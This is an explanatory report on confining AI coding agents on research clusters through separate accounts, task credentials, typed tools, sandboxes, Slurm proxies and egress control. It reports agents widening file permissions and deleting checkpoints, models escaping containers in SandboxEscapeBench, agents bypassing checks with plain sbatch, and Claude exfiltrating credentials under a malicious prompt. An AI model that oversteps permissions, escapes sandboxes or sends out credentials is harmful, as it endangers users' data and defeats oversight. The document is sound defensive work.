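
Only a file's owner or an administrator can change its permissions. An agent running under Ana's account can respond to a permission error by opening her files to everyone, as some agents on Harvard's cluster did. If the agent runs under its own account, `ana-agent`, it can do this only to files it created.

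Slurm can limit the new account separately from Ana's. The agent may not need to submit jobs to make a diagnosis. If it has to test a repair, the administrator could allow it one job at a time and cap its total GPU time. The agent couldn't cancel Ana's jobs, because Slurm would treat them as different users.

If the cluster hides users' jobs from each other, an agent running under its own account, `ana-agent`, can't see Ana's failed job. She would have to save the `sacct` output to a file the agent can read, or the site would have to make an exception.

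A separate account makes it much easier to attribute actions to the agent. File metadata, the process table and Slurm's records all contain the agent's user ID, so nobody has to infer from a process's ancestors whether an agent started it. The university still needs a record that `ana-agent` belongs to Ana, and she has to avoid running her own commands under that account. If she runs two agents under it, the user ID won't distinguish their actions.

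The university also has to create, renew and close these accounts. On Harvard's cluster, where about a fifth of users ran agents, that could mean hundreds of accounts. Ana couldn't change the permissions of files her agent made, and she would have to copy its proposed repairs into project A herself. I/O quotas and software licences tied to user IDs may need adjusting too.

### The agent gets a credential for one task

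A site can also issue a credential that covers one task and expires soon afterwards. Such a credential might let the agent read job records for project A until noon, so someone who stole it that evening could not use it.

A short-lived credential can still give broad access. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent system that normally runs on a researcher's laptop. The researcher logs in to the cluster once, with two-factor authentication, and the agent's tools reuse the connection for eight hours. The connection uses her ordinary credentials, so during that time it gives access to everything she can reach.

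*ASCEND* also proposes a narrower grant of permissions, which the system does not yet fully implement. An "action contract" would name the operation, the project directory, the cluster, the resources and a budget. The paper's example allows a job with one GPU for two hours, two retries and eight GPU-hours overall. A validator would refuse any request outside the contract.

A task credential can restrict what the agent gets from a service that checks it, such as a data-transfer service or a gateway to the scheduler. But the kernel doesn't check the credential when a process opens a file. If the agent's processes run as Ana, they can bypass the service and open project B's files directly, or submit a job with plain `sbatch`. The agent therefore also needs a separate account or a sandbox.

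Its main advantage over a second account is in attribution, because it can carry the identity of the task. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, explain why this matters. Let *E* be the set of logged events and *D* the set of delegations, meaning grants of authority from a user to an agent. The relation that an investigator wants is

*R* ⊆ *D* × *E*,

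which pairs each event with the delegation it belonged to. If nothing in the log encodes the delegation, then at least two different versions of *R* fit the same log, and no analysis of the log can decide between them.

The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the result. The paper's example, with six events in three office tools, doesn't illustrate the result because the two assignments it compares are identical. But the result holds without the example, and Ana can easily run into it. If she has one agent diagnosing project A and another making plots for project B, and a log entry records that her account read a calibration file both projects use, either agent could have read it.

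A session number identifies an agent's work only while that work stays in the session. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, point out that a retry may open a new session and a subagent may have its own. On a cluster, a batch job may start hours later on another node, as a child process of Slurm's own program. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that attaches a delegation number to each tool call as it happens and records which delegation led to which. The agent could write such a number into a job's comment field itself, but an investigator would then have to trust the agent to have recorded it correctly.

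Someone has to run the service that issues and checks these credentials. Ana also has to describe the task before it starts, or approve extensions while it runs.

### The agent gets typed tools instead of a shell

A typed tool accepts only certain kinds of input and performs a defined operation. Ana's agent could have one tool that takes a job number and returns the Slurm record, and another that returns the last few hundred lines of the job's output. With only these tools, the agent cannot delete `tmp_run` or read B's results, even if the log contains instructions to do so. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that access should depend on explicit permission instead of a list of prohibitions. Someone will soon complain if the designers forget to allow a useful operation, but a dangerous one they forget to prohibit may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

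*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes LARA-HPC, a system on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku that removes the shell and submits only fixed job templates that have passed a dry run. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a system that lets one agent work across several supercomputers through typed operations and checks each request against the available resources and the user's credit. The paper reports a trial on four production machines that collected 27 hours of operating data.

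*Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026), a talk on Purdue's approach, presents a tool server with operations such as `sacct`, `scancel` and `read_file`. The server also includes `run_command`, which lets the agent run shell commands, so the tool list doesn't limit what the agent can do. Purdue built the tools to give agents accurate knowledge of the cluster, and Lentner, who sums them up as "If you can SSH, your agent can too," doesn't claim that they limit the agent.

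Removing `run_command` wouldn't be enough, because an agent could still use the server's `write_file` tool to put any program into a job script and `sbatch` to have Slurm run it under Ana's account. A restricted set of tools has to leave out every such combination, or accept only templates, as LARA-HPC does.

*ASCEND* has a typed tool that checks job requests against the site's rules. Liu and colleagues tested it with 30 requests designed to break those rules. It rejected 29 and held the other for approval. It also denied 3 of 14 legitimate requests. The samples are small and the developers wrote the test cases, but wrongly refusing about a fifth of valid requests would frustrate users. The agent can also bypass the tool because it keeps an ordinary shell. In all four scientific cases in the paper, it submitted jobs with plain `sbatch`, so the tool didn't check them.

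*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, which proposes a competing design, identifies three gaps in systems that check an agent's jobs at launch. First, nothing monitors the job after the scheduler accepts it. Second, anyone who takes over the machine running the check can remove it. Third, some of these systems let the model choose resources within loose limits, and none refuses a command it can't fully parse.

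A tool server makes it easier to attribute actions because it can log every call with its inputs, provided the agent can't act except through the server. But it can also become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. If one server works for many researchers under a powerful account, and Ana's agent calls `read_file` on a path in someone else's project, the server must check Ana's permissions rather than its own. Purdue avoids this problem by running a separate server for each user over that user's own connection. A shared server would need users to delegate their identity to it with signed tokens, and Lentner lists the move from per-user servers to a shared one as an open question.

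The other drawback is that somebody must build and maintain the tools, which never cover everything. If finding the cause of Ana's crash requires running the program under a debugger, her agent can't find it.

The table shows how the four arrangements apply to Ana's errand, assuming that the second account has read-only access to A, the agent cannot bypass the credential check, and the typed tools return only job records and output.

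| Action or record | Runs as Ana | Second account | Task credential | Typed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failed job's log | Yes | Yes, once the ACL is in place | Yes | Yes |
| Read project B's results | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete `tmp_run` | Yes, if Ana can | No | Only if the grant covers deletion | No |
| Submit jobs | Up to Ana's limits | Up to its own limits | Up to the task's budget | No |
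| Identity in the records | Ana | `ana-agent` | Ana and the task | Ana, with each tool call |

### Separation between users

A cluster has to isolate its users from one another whether or not they run agents. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre has done this more thoroughly than most, and Prout and colleagues describe the settings in detail. They refer to Special Publication 800-223 for how research clusters differ from office systems. It is security guidance from the US standards institute NIST, and two of them helped write it.

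The centre uses the Linux option `hidepid=2` to hide users' processes from other users, and the Slurm option `PrivateData` to hide their jobs. Hiding processes also protected the centre from a Slurm vulnerability, made public in 2020, before anyone there knew about it. Support staff who need to see everything can join an exempt group for one session. Another setting lets users log in only to compute nodes where they have a running job.

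Every user's default group contains only that user, and the administrator owns the home directories, so users can't open them to others. Each approved project group has a steward who decides who belongs to it. A kernel patch stops ordinary users from giving everyone on the machine access to a file, even if they run the command for it. The patch also confines ACLs to members of a group, so a steward would first have to approve `ana-agent` as a member.

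Temporary directories are harder to keep private. On the Lincoln systems, other users can't read a file in `/tmp` but can still see its name. A site can hide the names by giving each user or job its own private `/tmp`. Slurm has a plugin that does this for jobs.

The internal network needs its own rules. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) explains that clusters traditionally let any user's program connect to any other inside the system. An ordinary firewall decides by address and port, which doesn't help when researchers write new programs every week. The Lincoln firewall checks who owns the programs at both ends. It allows a new connection if both belong to the same user, or if the connecting user belongs to the main group of the listening program. It doesn't check the connection again after allowing it. The rule doesn't cover programs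 that set up connections directly through the cluster's fast interconnect, without the usual protocols.

Graphics processors don't clear their memory between jobs, so the centre clears it after each one to stop the next user from reading leftover data.

Prout and colleagues want these measures to confine the damage from faulty code to a single user's account. If the agent runs under Ana's account, the damage can still extend to everything she can reach. If it has its own account, the same measures prevent it from seeing her processes, entering her home directory or connecting to a notebook she is running, unless the site allows it. A university that already separates its users this way has much of what it needs to separate their agents.

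### Familiar hazards or a new kind of user

Lentner believes that agents speed up familiar errors but don't make them larger. Researchers deleted project directories and used up allocations before they had agents. Lentner therefore argues that centres should strengthen the protections they have instead of inventing new ones. He matches each hazard to existing defences, such as quotas and job limits for overuse, and regularly changed credentials with narrow permissions for leaked keys.

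For deletion, Lentner relies on confirmation prompts and "root squash", a setting that makes a storage server treat an administrator on another machine as an ordinary user. Root squash wouldn't have saved Ana's checkpoints, because her agent deleted them as Ana, with no administrator rights, leaving only the confirmation prompt to protect them. The history in Hardy's paper supports Lentner more strongly. Hardy warned that a user who runs a program gives it the user's authority, and that a malicious program can exploit this. A sentence in a log can now have the same effect as a malicious program.

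Zheng and colleagues want clusters to treat agents as "first-class principals", with interfaces and policies suited to how agents work. They reject a ban because it would be hard to enforce and would give up the benefits of agents. They also reject treating agents as ordinary users, because the way agents work strains the scheduler and storage. Limiting an agent's file searches is difficult because each tool call starts a new process and one user may run several agents, so neither a process nor an account corresponds to a single agent. A limit low enough to stop an agent from overloading the storage might also slow a legitimate parallel job.

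The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Zheng and colleagues mostly worry about load, policy and leaked data, and don't propose any particular system of accounts. Lentner, who calls the work unfinished, asks whether agents and people could one day have distinguishable identities with different access. A second Unix account would provide this through groups, ACLs and Slurm limits, which centres have used for years. The kernel would treat the agent as a separate principal, and Ana would still be responsible for it. This seems worth the administrative work for any agent that runs unattended. Counting several agents separately would still require something like Mishra and Sharad's delegation numbers.

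### When nobody knows what the task needs

All the narrower arrangements cause a problem if project A's job depends on the calibration file in project B. An agent confined to A would follow the path in the job script and get "permission denied". The error is useful as long as the agent reports it and stops, because Ana, who knows what the file is, can then decide whether the agent should read it.

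Some services already let an agent request more permissions as it needs them. Purdue's tools for Globus, a service that moves research data between sites, return a structured message naming the exact permission a request needs if the user hasn't granted it. The agent can then ask for that permission and try again. This suits exploratory work if a person sees the request before the permission takes effect. If the agent can obtain the permission on its own, starting with narrow permissions protects very little.

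On the file system, Ana could ask the file's owner for an ACL entry that lets `ana-agent` read that one file. Ordinary ACL entries don't expire, so someone has to remember to delete it. Deleting it may also come too late to stop the agent from reading the file. Saltzer and Schroeder want every access checked, but Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, not each time it reads from it, so an agent that already has the file open can go on reading. The agent may also have already sent the file's text to the model provider before the entry is deleted.

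Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that dealt with information after its release by giving every output file the highest classification of anything the program had read. Under that rule, once the agent had read a file from B, everything it wrote would count as B's material. This would stop B's results from reaching A's members in a report, but it would also keep the report from the people who need to repair the job, unless a member of B cleared it first. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system could similarly track text from outside sources and refuse sensitive actions, such as changing permissions, when the instruction to take them comes only from that text.

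A budget works better than a list of permitted files when the user can't predict what the agent will need. Ana may not know which tests will explain the crash, but she can decide that they aren't worth more than eight GPU-hours. In *Diamond Agent*, an AI assistant drafts the resource limits from the user's description of the task, and ordinary code enforces them. Because the limits come from that description, a poisoned log that the agent reads later can't loosen them. There is no comparable number for confidential data, though, since even one paragraph of B's results may be too much.

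Frequent refusals can also lead users to grant too much access. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into an unfamiliar language. If Ana has to write an ACL entry five times in an afternoon, she will probably put `ana-agent` in group B and forget about it. A workable compromise is to let the agent read everything in project A, write only to a separate directory, and enter another project only with Ana's approval. She would then be interrupted when the search reaches project B, where her judgement is most useful, and not for every file.

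## Sandboxing files, processes and system calls

Ana's university may take weeks to create an account such as `ana-agent`, or may never create one. In the meantime, she can restrict the agent herself by running it, or the commands it issues, in a sandbox. She often doesn't need an administrator for this, because Linux lets an ordinary process give up access it already has.

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files, processes, system calls and connections while the program runs, and every process the program starts inherits those limits. A sandbox can only take permissions away, so if a file's permission bits deny Ana access, no sandbox setting will let her agent open it.

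With an approval prompt, a person or a classifier reads the text `python fix.py` before the command starts and decides whether it may run. Once approved, the program can do whatever Ana can do. A sandbox still applies, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". A resource quota limits only how much a program uses, so a job with a 4 GB memory limit can still read all of project B. Containers cause the most confusion. Many researchers use them only to package software, so that a program finds the same Python version and libraries on every cluster. Such a container may leave the home directory and all the project storage accessible, in which case it confines the program very little.

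In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to give private data to a program someone else wrote and be sure that the program passes none of it on. He noted that a program can leak data through channels meant for other purposes, such as the bill for its use, or even through its effect on the machine's load. By this standard no sandbox confines Ana's agent, because Claude Code sends the files it reads to the model provider whether or not it is sandboxed, as Anthropic acknowledges.

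A sandbox can limit the harm an agent does, even if the model is no more reliable than before. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. According to the company, training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible harm keeps growing as agents get more access.

### The mechanisms, one at a time

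A **namespace** gives a process its own version of something that the whole machine normally shares. Linux has eight kinds, including namespaces for process IDs, for the file tree, for network interfaces and for user IDs. On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes with bubblewrap, a small program that combines several of them. When a harness starts a command through bubblewrap, roughly the following happens:

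1. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace, which lets an ordinary user set up the other namespaces without root.
2. It creates a mount namespace with an empty file tree.
3. It adds bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in the new tree, and can make it read-only there even if Ana can write to it elsewhere.
4. It gives the command its own process namespace, so that the command can't see or stop Ana's other processes.
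5. It loads a filter for system calls and starts the command.

If project B isn't mounted in a program's file tree, its path doesn't exist for that program. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's comparison of these techniques, describes namespaces as "visibility walls" rather than security boundaries, because the program still makes system calls to the host's kernel and could exploit a flaw there. That weakness matters against an attacker with an exploit, but most of the trouble that agents caused on Harvard's cluster came from ordinary commands, which can't delete a directory that isn't in their file tree.

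**Seccomp** is the filter in step 5. The kernel checks each system call against a short program that allows or refuses it. Linux has about 340 system calls, and the standard filter in Docker, the most common container program outside research clusters, blocks 40 to 50 of them. Seccomp can stop a program from mounting file systems or restarting the machine, but it can't allow access to project A's files while blocking project B's, because the filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, and the argument for a file name is only an address in memory.

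**Landlock** restricts file access without building a new file tree. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the kinds of access it needs in each. The kernel then denies all other file access to that process and its descendants, and none of them can undo the restriction. According to agent-sandbox's *Architecture*, the documentation for one developer's sandbox for coding agents on clusters, a program under Landlock alone can still see all users' process IDs that the host shows it, and it shares memory areas with the host. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap won't run.

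**Control groups** limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can start. They protect the other users on Ana's node from an agent that launches a thousand processes, but they don't restrict which files the agent can access.

**gVisor** puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that reimplements about 200 Linux system calls using only about 70 of the host's own. A separate process handles its file access. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then a way to reach the host through those 70 or so calls.

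A **small virtual machine**, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's. Firecracker runs microVMs with very few emulated devices. Kata Containers puts an ordinary container inside a microVM.

| Mechanism | What it still shares with the host | What a flaw in the host's kernel would mean | Speed, as shayon.dev rates it |
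|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces and bind mounts | The kernel and every mounted directory | The program could get out | Fast |
| Seccomp | The kernel, apart from the blocked calls | No protection if the flaw is in an allowed call | Fast |
| Landlock | The kernel, the process list and local services | The program could get out | Not rated |
| Control groups | Everything | No protection | Not rated |
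| gVisor | About 70 system calls | Usually out of reach, because the Sentry handles the call | Moderate, worst for heavy file traffic |
| MicroVM | The processor, the hypervisor and a few emulated devices | Out of reach unless the flaw is in the virtualization code | Slower, with more memory per machine |

The last column contains one engineer's ratings, not measurements. A centre whose jobs read terabytes from shared storage would have to time its own programs under gVisor before adopting it.

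The programs that set up containers also have flaws. In January 2024, a flaw in runc, the standard program for starting containers, gave containers access to the host's files even though their namespaces were intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025. Centres therefore need to update their container software as promptly as the kernel.

*How we contain Claude across products* (Willison, 2026) says that Anthropic uses gVisor for its website's chat service, bubblewrap for Claude Code on Linux, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent. Bubblewrap is the lightest of the three and the most likely to run on Ana's cluster.

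### Whether capable agents can get out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a joint project of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that measures how well agents break out of containers when told to. Each of its 18 tasks puts an agent in a container with one deliberately added weakness that is documented in the security literature. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container's settings or the program that runs it, and six are in the kernel. The agent succeeds if it can read a file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

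The agent knows that it should escape but not which weakness is present. It usually has root inside the container, and nobody is monitoring it. In the original runs, each model attempted every task five times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs. The paper gives the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 49% in one place and 56% in another. Both models did well on common configuration mistakes and succeeded in 40% of runs on medium-difficulty tasks. No model solved any of the hardest tasks.

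These results were out of date within about two months. In an update to the paper, Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in five attempts on every task, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The comparison with the earlier results isn't quite fair, because the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier budget, and "at least once in five" is an easier standard than a share of all runs. Still, Mythos Preview failed only 14 times, a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts.

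In all 14 failures, the agent had crashed its own sandbox. These crashes did no harm in the benchmark, and Marchand and colleagues note that a crash would also attract attention in practice. But some of them, typically those that followed attacks on the kernel, took down the entire virtual machine. On a shared compute node where containers use the host's kernel, a similar crash could end everyone's jobs.

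Ana's risk is still much smaller than 84%. Nobody has planted a weakness in her cluster or told her agent to find one, and cluster users usually have neither Docker nor the management software that several tasks depend on. The kernel tasks are closer to her situation, because bubblewrap also leaves the kernel exposed. A centre that delays kernel updates to avoid interrupting long jobs leaves known flaws open, as the benchmark does on purpose.

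A model can also score low because it stops trying, rather than because it lacks skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, well below GPT-5, but it stopped trying in 92% of the runs it failed. Such reluctance is uneven, so a centre can't rely on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes RedCode, a benchmark of more than 4,000 cases, in which agents refused risky operations on the system more readily than they refused subtly faulty code.

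Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient. They also cite the NCSC, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it for further restrictions. This setup is sensible for a company that runs strangers' code, but few research clusters can offer it to every user who starts an agent.

### Users without root, graphics processors and shared storage

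Users who can start Docker containers effectively have root access, so clusters generally use Apptainer instead. OpenHands' *Apptainer Sandbox* gives the same reason for running its agent server in Apptainer at universities. But Apptainer's developers wanted programs in a container to work closely with the cluster. According to agent-sandbox's *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, a default Apptainer container shares the host's process list, network, environment variables, `/tmp` and the user's home directory, including the login keys in it. An agent in such a container can access nearly as much as one outside it.

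The `--containall` option gives the container its own process list, a private `/tmp` and an empty home directory, but it adds no seccomp filter and leaves the network shared. Ana also has to check what the site mounts automatically, because a mounted project directory is as accessible inside the container as outside.

Sandboxing without root has drawbacks for administrators. Some tools use a helper program that runs as root no matter who starts it, so a flaw in the helper can make any user root. By the same developer's count, 12 of 18 published flaws in one such tool, Firejail, let users become root. Bubblewrap had four published flaws, none since 2020, and none of them led to root. The developer warns that this is personal research and not an audit, and such counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. Bubblewrap avoids the helper by relying on user namespaces, which recent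 versions of Ubuntu restrict by default. If a centre allows them, its limits on which Apptainer containers users may run stop being effective.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make the stronger mechanisms harder to use. By design, Firecracker can't pass a physical GPU through to its virtual machines, though some other small virtual machines can use one. A container can use the GPU through the host's driver, but the sandbox must then allow access to the device, which exposes a large piece of kernel code. System call filters also have to make exceptions for GPUs. The agent-sandbox project's filter allows a system call that creates files in memory because common GPU libraries need it.

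Parallel file systems are harder to reach from a virtual machine than from a container. A container can bind-mount a directory that the node already has. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it needs its own connection to the storage, and many storage servers accept whatever user ID the connecting machine sends. If Ana were root in such a machine, she could impersonate any user. The centre would therefore have to run the connection for her, which may be why most guidance for cluster users doesn't go beyond containers. None of these mechanisms stops an agent from overloading the metadata servers by searching a directory it is allowed to read.

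### A sandbox for commands or for the whole harness

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands that the agent runs and the processes they start. It doesn't cover the harness, its tools for reading and editing files, its MCP servers or its hooks, which are commands that users set to run at fixed points in a session. The file tools follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. If Ana forbids sandboxed commands to read project B, running `cat results.csv` there fails, but that restriction doesn't stop the harness's file-reading tool. She would need a second rule to block that tool, and she might never notice that it was missing.

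The sandbox is also off by default. Even after Ana turns it on, commands can still run without it. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless a setting makes it stop, and on a cluster Ana can't install system packages to fix this. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. In auto mode the classifier decides on that request, but if Ana has written a rule that allows the command, it reruns without any check. A strict setting turns these reruns off.

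Codex has tighter defaults, and its sandbox is on from the start. In a folder without version control, it recommends starting in read-only mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, in which users combine rules for reading, writing and network access into named profiles. On Linux, Codex refuses certain combinations of rules that the machine can't enforce. The profiles also cover commands, while MCP servers and app connectors have their own controls.

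The alternative is to run the whole harness inside the sandbox, so that one set of limits covers every tool. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program in research preview, does this with the same bubblewrap isolation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) tells users of one of its research systems to run Claude Code in an Apptainer container, where Slurm commands and the site's software modules still work. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for agents that run fully unattended.

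Putting the harness itself in a sandbox creates two problems that sandboxing only its commands mostly avoids. The harness needs its login for the model provider, so that credential must be in the sandbox too. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal Codex's credentials. The harness also needs to write its settings and session files, and some of those settings determine what it will run next time, so a change to them could outlast the sandbox.

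Claude Code's command sandbox therefore blocks writes to its settings, shell startup files and certain git files, even in directories the agent can otherwise write to. The separate runtime protects a similar list. On Linux, however, it builds this list only at launch and doesn't protect anything the session creates later, so Anthropic advises users to check the writable directories after an unattended run.

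Sandboxing the whole harness is better for a task like Ana's, provided that she gives it a provider login she can revoke and keeps every other credential out of the sandbox. She then has only one boundary to check, whereas with a command sandbox she would also have to check the rules for the file tools and each MCP server separately.

### What workspace-write mode leaves open

NERSC, the US computing centre that runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, recommends running coding agents in "workspace-write" mode, in which the agent may write inside one working directory and needs permission to change anything elsewhere. NERSC suggests a working directory in the user's home or scratch space. If the files are in shared project storage, the user first copies them into the working directory, and the agent can read the originals but not change them. NERSC also advises users to keep the working directory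 under version control and commit often.

This would have saved Ana's checkpoints, because `tmp_run` was in project A's own storage, outside any such workspace. NERSC adds that the tests, build tools and package managers an agent starts must inherit the sandbox, or the boundary is weaker than it looks.

The mode does almost nothing to protect confidentiality. According to NERSC, the agent can read everything the user can, which for Ana includes project B's unpublished results and the keys in her home directory. Claude Code's command sandbox also lets commands read nearly the whole machine by default, including credential files, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide. A practical reason for such broad access is that a failed job may depend on a library, a site configuration file or a colleague's example, which the agent can then find without asking.

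Temporary directories are another gap. Codex counts `/tmp` as part of the workspace by default, so on a node with a shared `/tmp`, the agent can change any of Ana's temporary files there, including those belonging to her other programs. Claude Code instead gives sandboxed commands a per-user temporary directory.

NERSC also writes that most agents start in workspace-write mode, so the user only has to launch them from the working directory. This is roughly true of Codex in a folder under version control, but not of Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default. A researcher who did only what NERSC advises would run Claude Code with no enforced limit on shell commands.

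For users who want no approval prompts, NERSC suggests a container with no network access and read-only access to the data. If the harness runs inside that container and the model runs outside the cluster, the agent can't work because the harness can't reach the model. Either the harness or the model has to move, or the container needs limited network access, which the next section covers.

### A policy for Ana's errand

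A stricter policy starts from an empty file tree and adds only what the diagnosis needs. The paths in this table are invented.

| Resource | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/scratch/ana/A-copy`, a copy of project A's code and job scripts | Read and write | The agent can try a repair without changing the original |
| Project A's raw data, job logs and checkpoints | Read only | They are evidence, and some are irreplaceable |
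| Project B | Absent | The task doesn't mention it |
| Ana's home directory | Replaced by an empty one | It contains login keys and access tokens |
| The harness's settings and provider login | Present, with settings that affect later sessions read-only | The harness can't work without them |
| `/tmp` and `/dev/shm` | Private, empty at the start | Other programs' temporary data stays out of reach |
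| System programs and libraries | Read only | Compilers and scripts need them |
| Ana's other processes | Invisible | The agent has no reason to stop them |
| System calls for mounting file systems, loading code into the kernel or restarting the machine | Blocked | A diagnosis never needs them |

Programs often receive access keys through environment variables, so the agent-sandbox project removes variables whose names match patterns such as `*_TOKEN` before it starts the agent.

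Ana could express much of this as a Codex profile. OpenAI's example profile denies access to the whole file system, then makes a minimal set of system paths readable and the workspace writable. She would add a line to make project A's data readable, which works because a more specific rule overrides a broader one. The example also denies access to `/tmp`, so a compiler that needs temporary space may fail, whereas bubblewrap can supply an empty, private `/tmp`. The profile covers only commands, so Ana would still have to check any MCP servers she has connected.

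With the policy in place, the attempt to delete `tmp_run` fails with a read-only file system error. The agent can still change scripts in the copy, and OpenAI warns that other people or programs may later run a changed script outside the sandbox. Ana will do that if the repair looks good, so she should read the differences before she copies anything back to project A.

### A submitted batch job

If the agent finds a likely cause and submits a short test with `sbatch`, Slurm starts the job on a compute node with Ana's usual access. None of the sandbox's limits apply there, so the job can read project B and the keys in Ana's home directory, however carefully she wrote the sandbox policy.

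The default sandboxes may block the submission by accident. `sbatch` has to contact Slurm's central manager, so it should fail in both Codex, which turns the network off, and Claude Code, whose sandbox gives commands no direct network access. Ana will then be tempted to exempt `sbatch` from the sandbox, but Anthropic warns against exempting any command that runs a script the agent can edit.

The agent-sandbox project uses a proxy to sandbox the Slurm jobs that an agent submits. Inside the sandbox, it hides the real Slurm programs and the service that proves the user's identity to Slurm, and it provides stand-ins with the same names as the programs. The stand-in for `sbatch` passes the request to a process outside the sandbox. That process accepts only about 40 known options, checks that the job's working directory is inside the project directory, and wraps the job in the same kind of sandbox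 before submitting it. The proxy does the same for commands that the agent launches with `srun` from a login node, but it refuses interactive terminal sessions.

The other Slurm commands also go through the proxy. `sacct` returns only Ana's own jobs, which is enough to find the failed one, but the list also includes the names of her jobs in project B. By default, `scancel` works only on jobs submitted from a sandbox for the same project, so an agent that guessed what "cancel my job" meant could cancel one of its own jobs but not last week's long simulation.

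It is less clear how far to trust this. With Landlock instead of bubblewrap, the agent can bypass the proxy, and the developer recommends bubblewrap or Firejail wherever a site needs a hard boundary. But the project's comparison with Apptainer calls the Slurm wrapping "a soft boundary" without limiting that to Landlock. One person develops the software, and a single option that the filter wrongly accepts could defeat the protection.

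A second account restricts submitted jobs more reliably than a sandbox does. If the agent submits jobs as `ana-agent`, every compute node applies that account's permissions however the job began, whereas a sandbox exists only where a program creates it. Without a second account, the simplest option is to leave `sbatch` blocked. The agent writes the test script, and Ana reads it and submits it herself.

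### A symbolic link

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file. When a program opens the link, the kernel follows the path to the other file. Suppose project A's directory contains a link named `calibration.dat` to project B's calibration file, and the agent tries to open the link to read the data.

A harness that checked only whether the path begins with the name of the working directory would allow the read. The kernel follows the link and checks its target. In a bubblewrap sandbox without project B, the target doesn't exist, so the agent gets "No such file or directory". Under Landlock, the target exists but is outside the permitted directories, so the agent gets "Permission denied". In workspace-write mode, the agent can read everything, including this file, and only an attempt to change the file through the link would fail.

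Bubblewrap keeps project B hidden from the agent but could cause it to misdiagnose a crash. Inside the sandbox, the link to the calibration file is broken, so the agent might report that the file is missing, even though it was there when the job ran outside the sandbox. Ana can prevent this by telling the agent at the start that some directories are hidden and that it should report a broken link without drawing conclusions from it.

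If the agent turns out to need the file, Ana can end the session and start another with that single file mounted read-only. Unlike an ACL entry, the mount disappears when the sandbox closes. Ana still has to be sure that project B's members would allow the access.

Links also matter when Ana makes the copy. `cp -r` copies a link as a link. With the option `-L`, which people add to get rid of broken links, `cp` copies the file that the link leads to. If Ana used `-L`, a copy of Project B's calibration data would be an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, and every sandbox described here would let the agent read it.

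## Controlling what the agent can reach over the network

Ana's sandbox policy stops her agent from changing project A's data, but the agent can still read the data and, if it has an open network connection, send it elsewhere. File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent could send out login keys if its network access isn't limited. Without file limits, the agent could get around network limits by altering something that runs outside the sandbox.

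In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction came from the user, so defences designed to detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the agent's environment could have stopped the transfer, by restricting file access and egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox or the server. NVIDIA's security testers call egress control mandatory, partly because it also stops remote shells, connections through which an outsider can run commands on the machine.

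### One request under three arrangements

Suppose the agent suspects that a recent change to project A's code caused the crash. It runs `git fetch` to download the code's history from a private GitHub repository.

The simplest option, and the default for commands in Codex, is to block all traffic. The sandbox gives the command a network namespace with no connection to the outside, so `git` can't even look up GitHub's address. Ana would have to fetch the history herself before the session.

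Under the second arrangement, the agent may connect only to destinations on an allowlist. In Claude Code's sandbox, the command still has no direct connection, but the harness runs a proxy, a program that relays traffic, outside the sandbox. When `git` requests github.com, the proxy checks that name against the list. If the name is listed, the proxy opens an encrypted tunnel whose contents it can't read. If not, Ana gets a prompt, or in auto mode the classifier reviews the command and the hosts it needs. A strict setting blocks unlisted hosts outright. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect.

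Codex can also filter by hostname, but the filter is a separate setting from network access. If Ana turns on network access and forgets to set the filter, commands can connect to any host.

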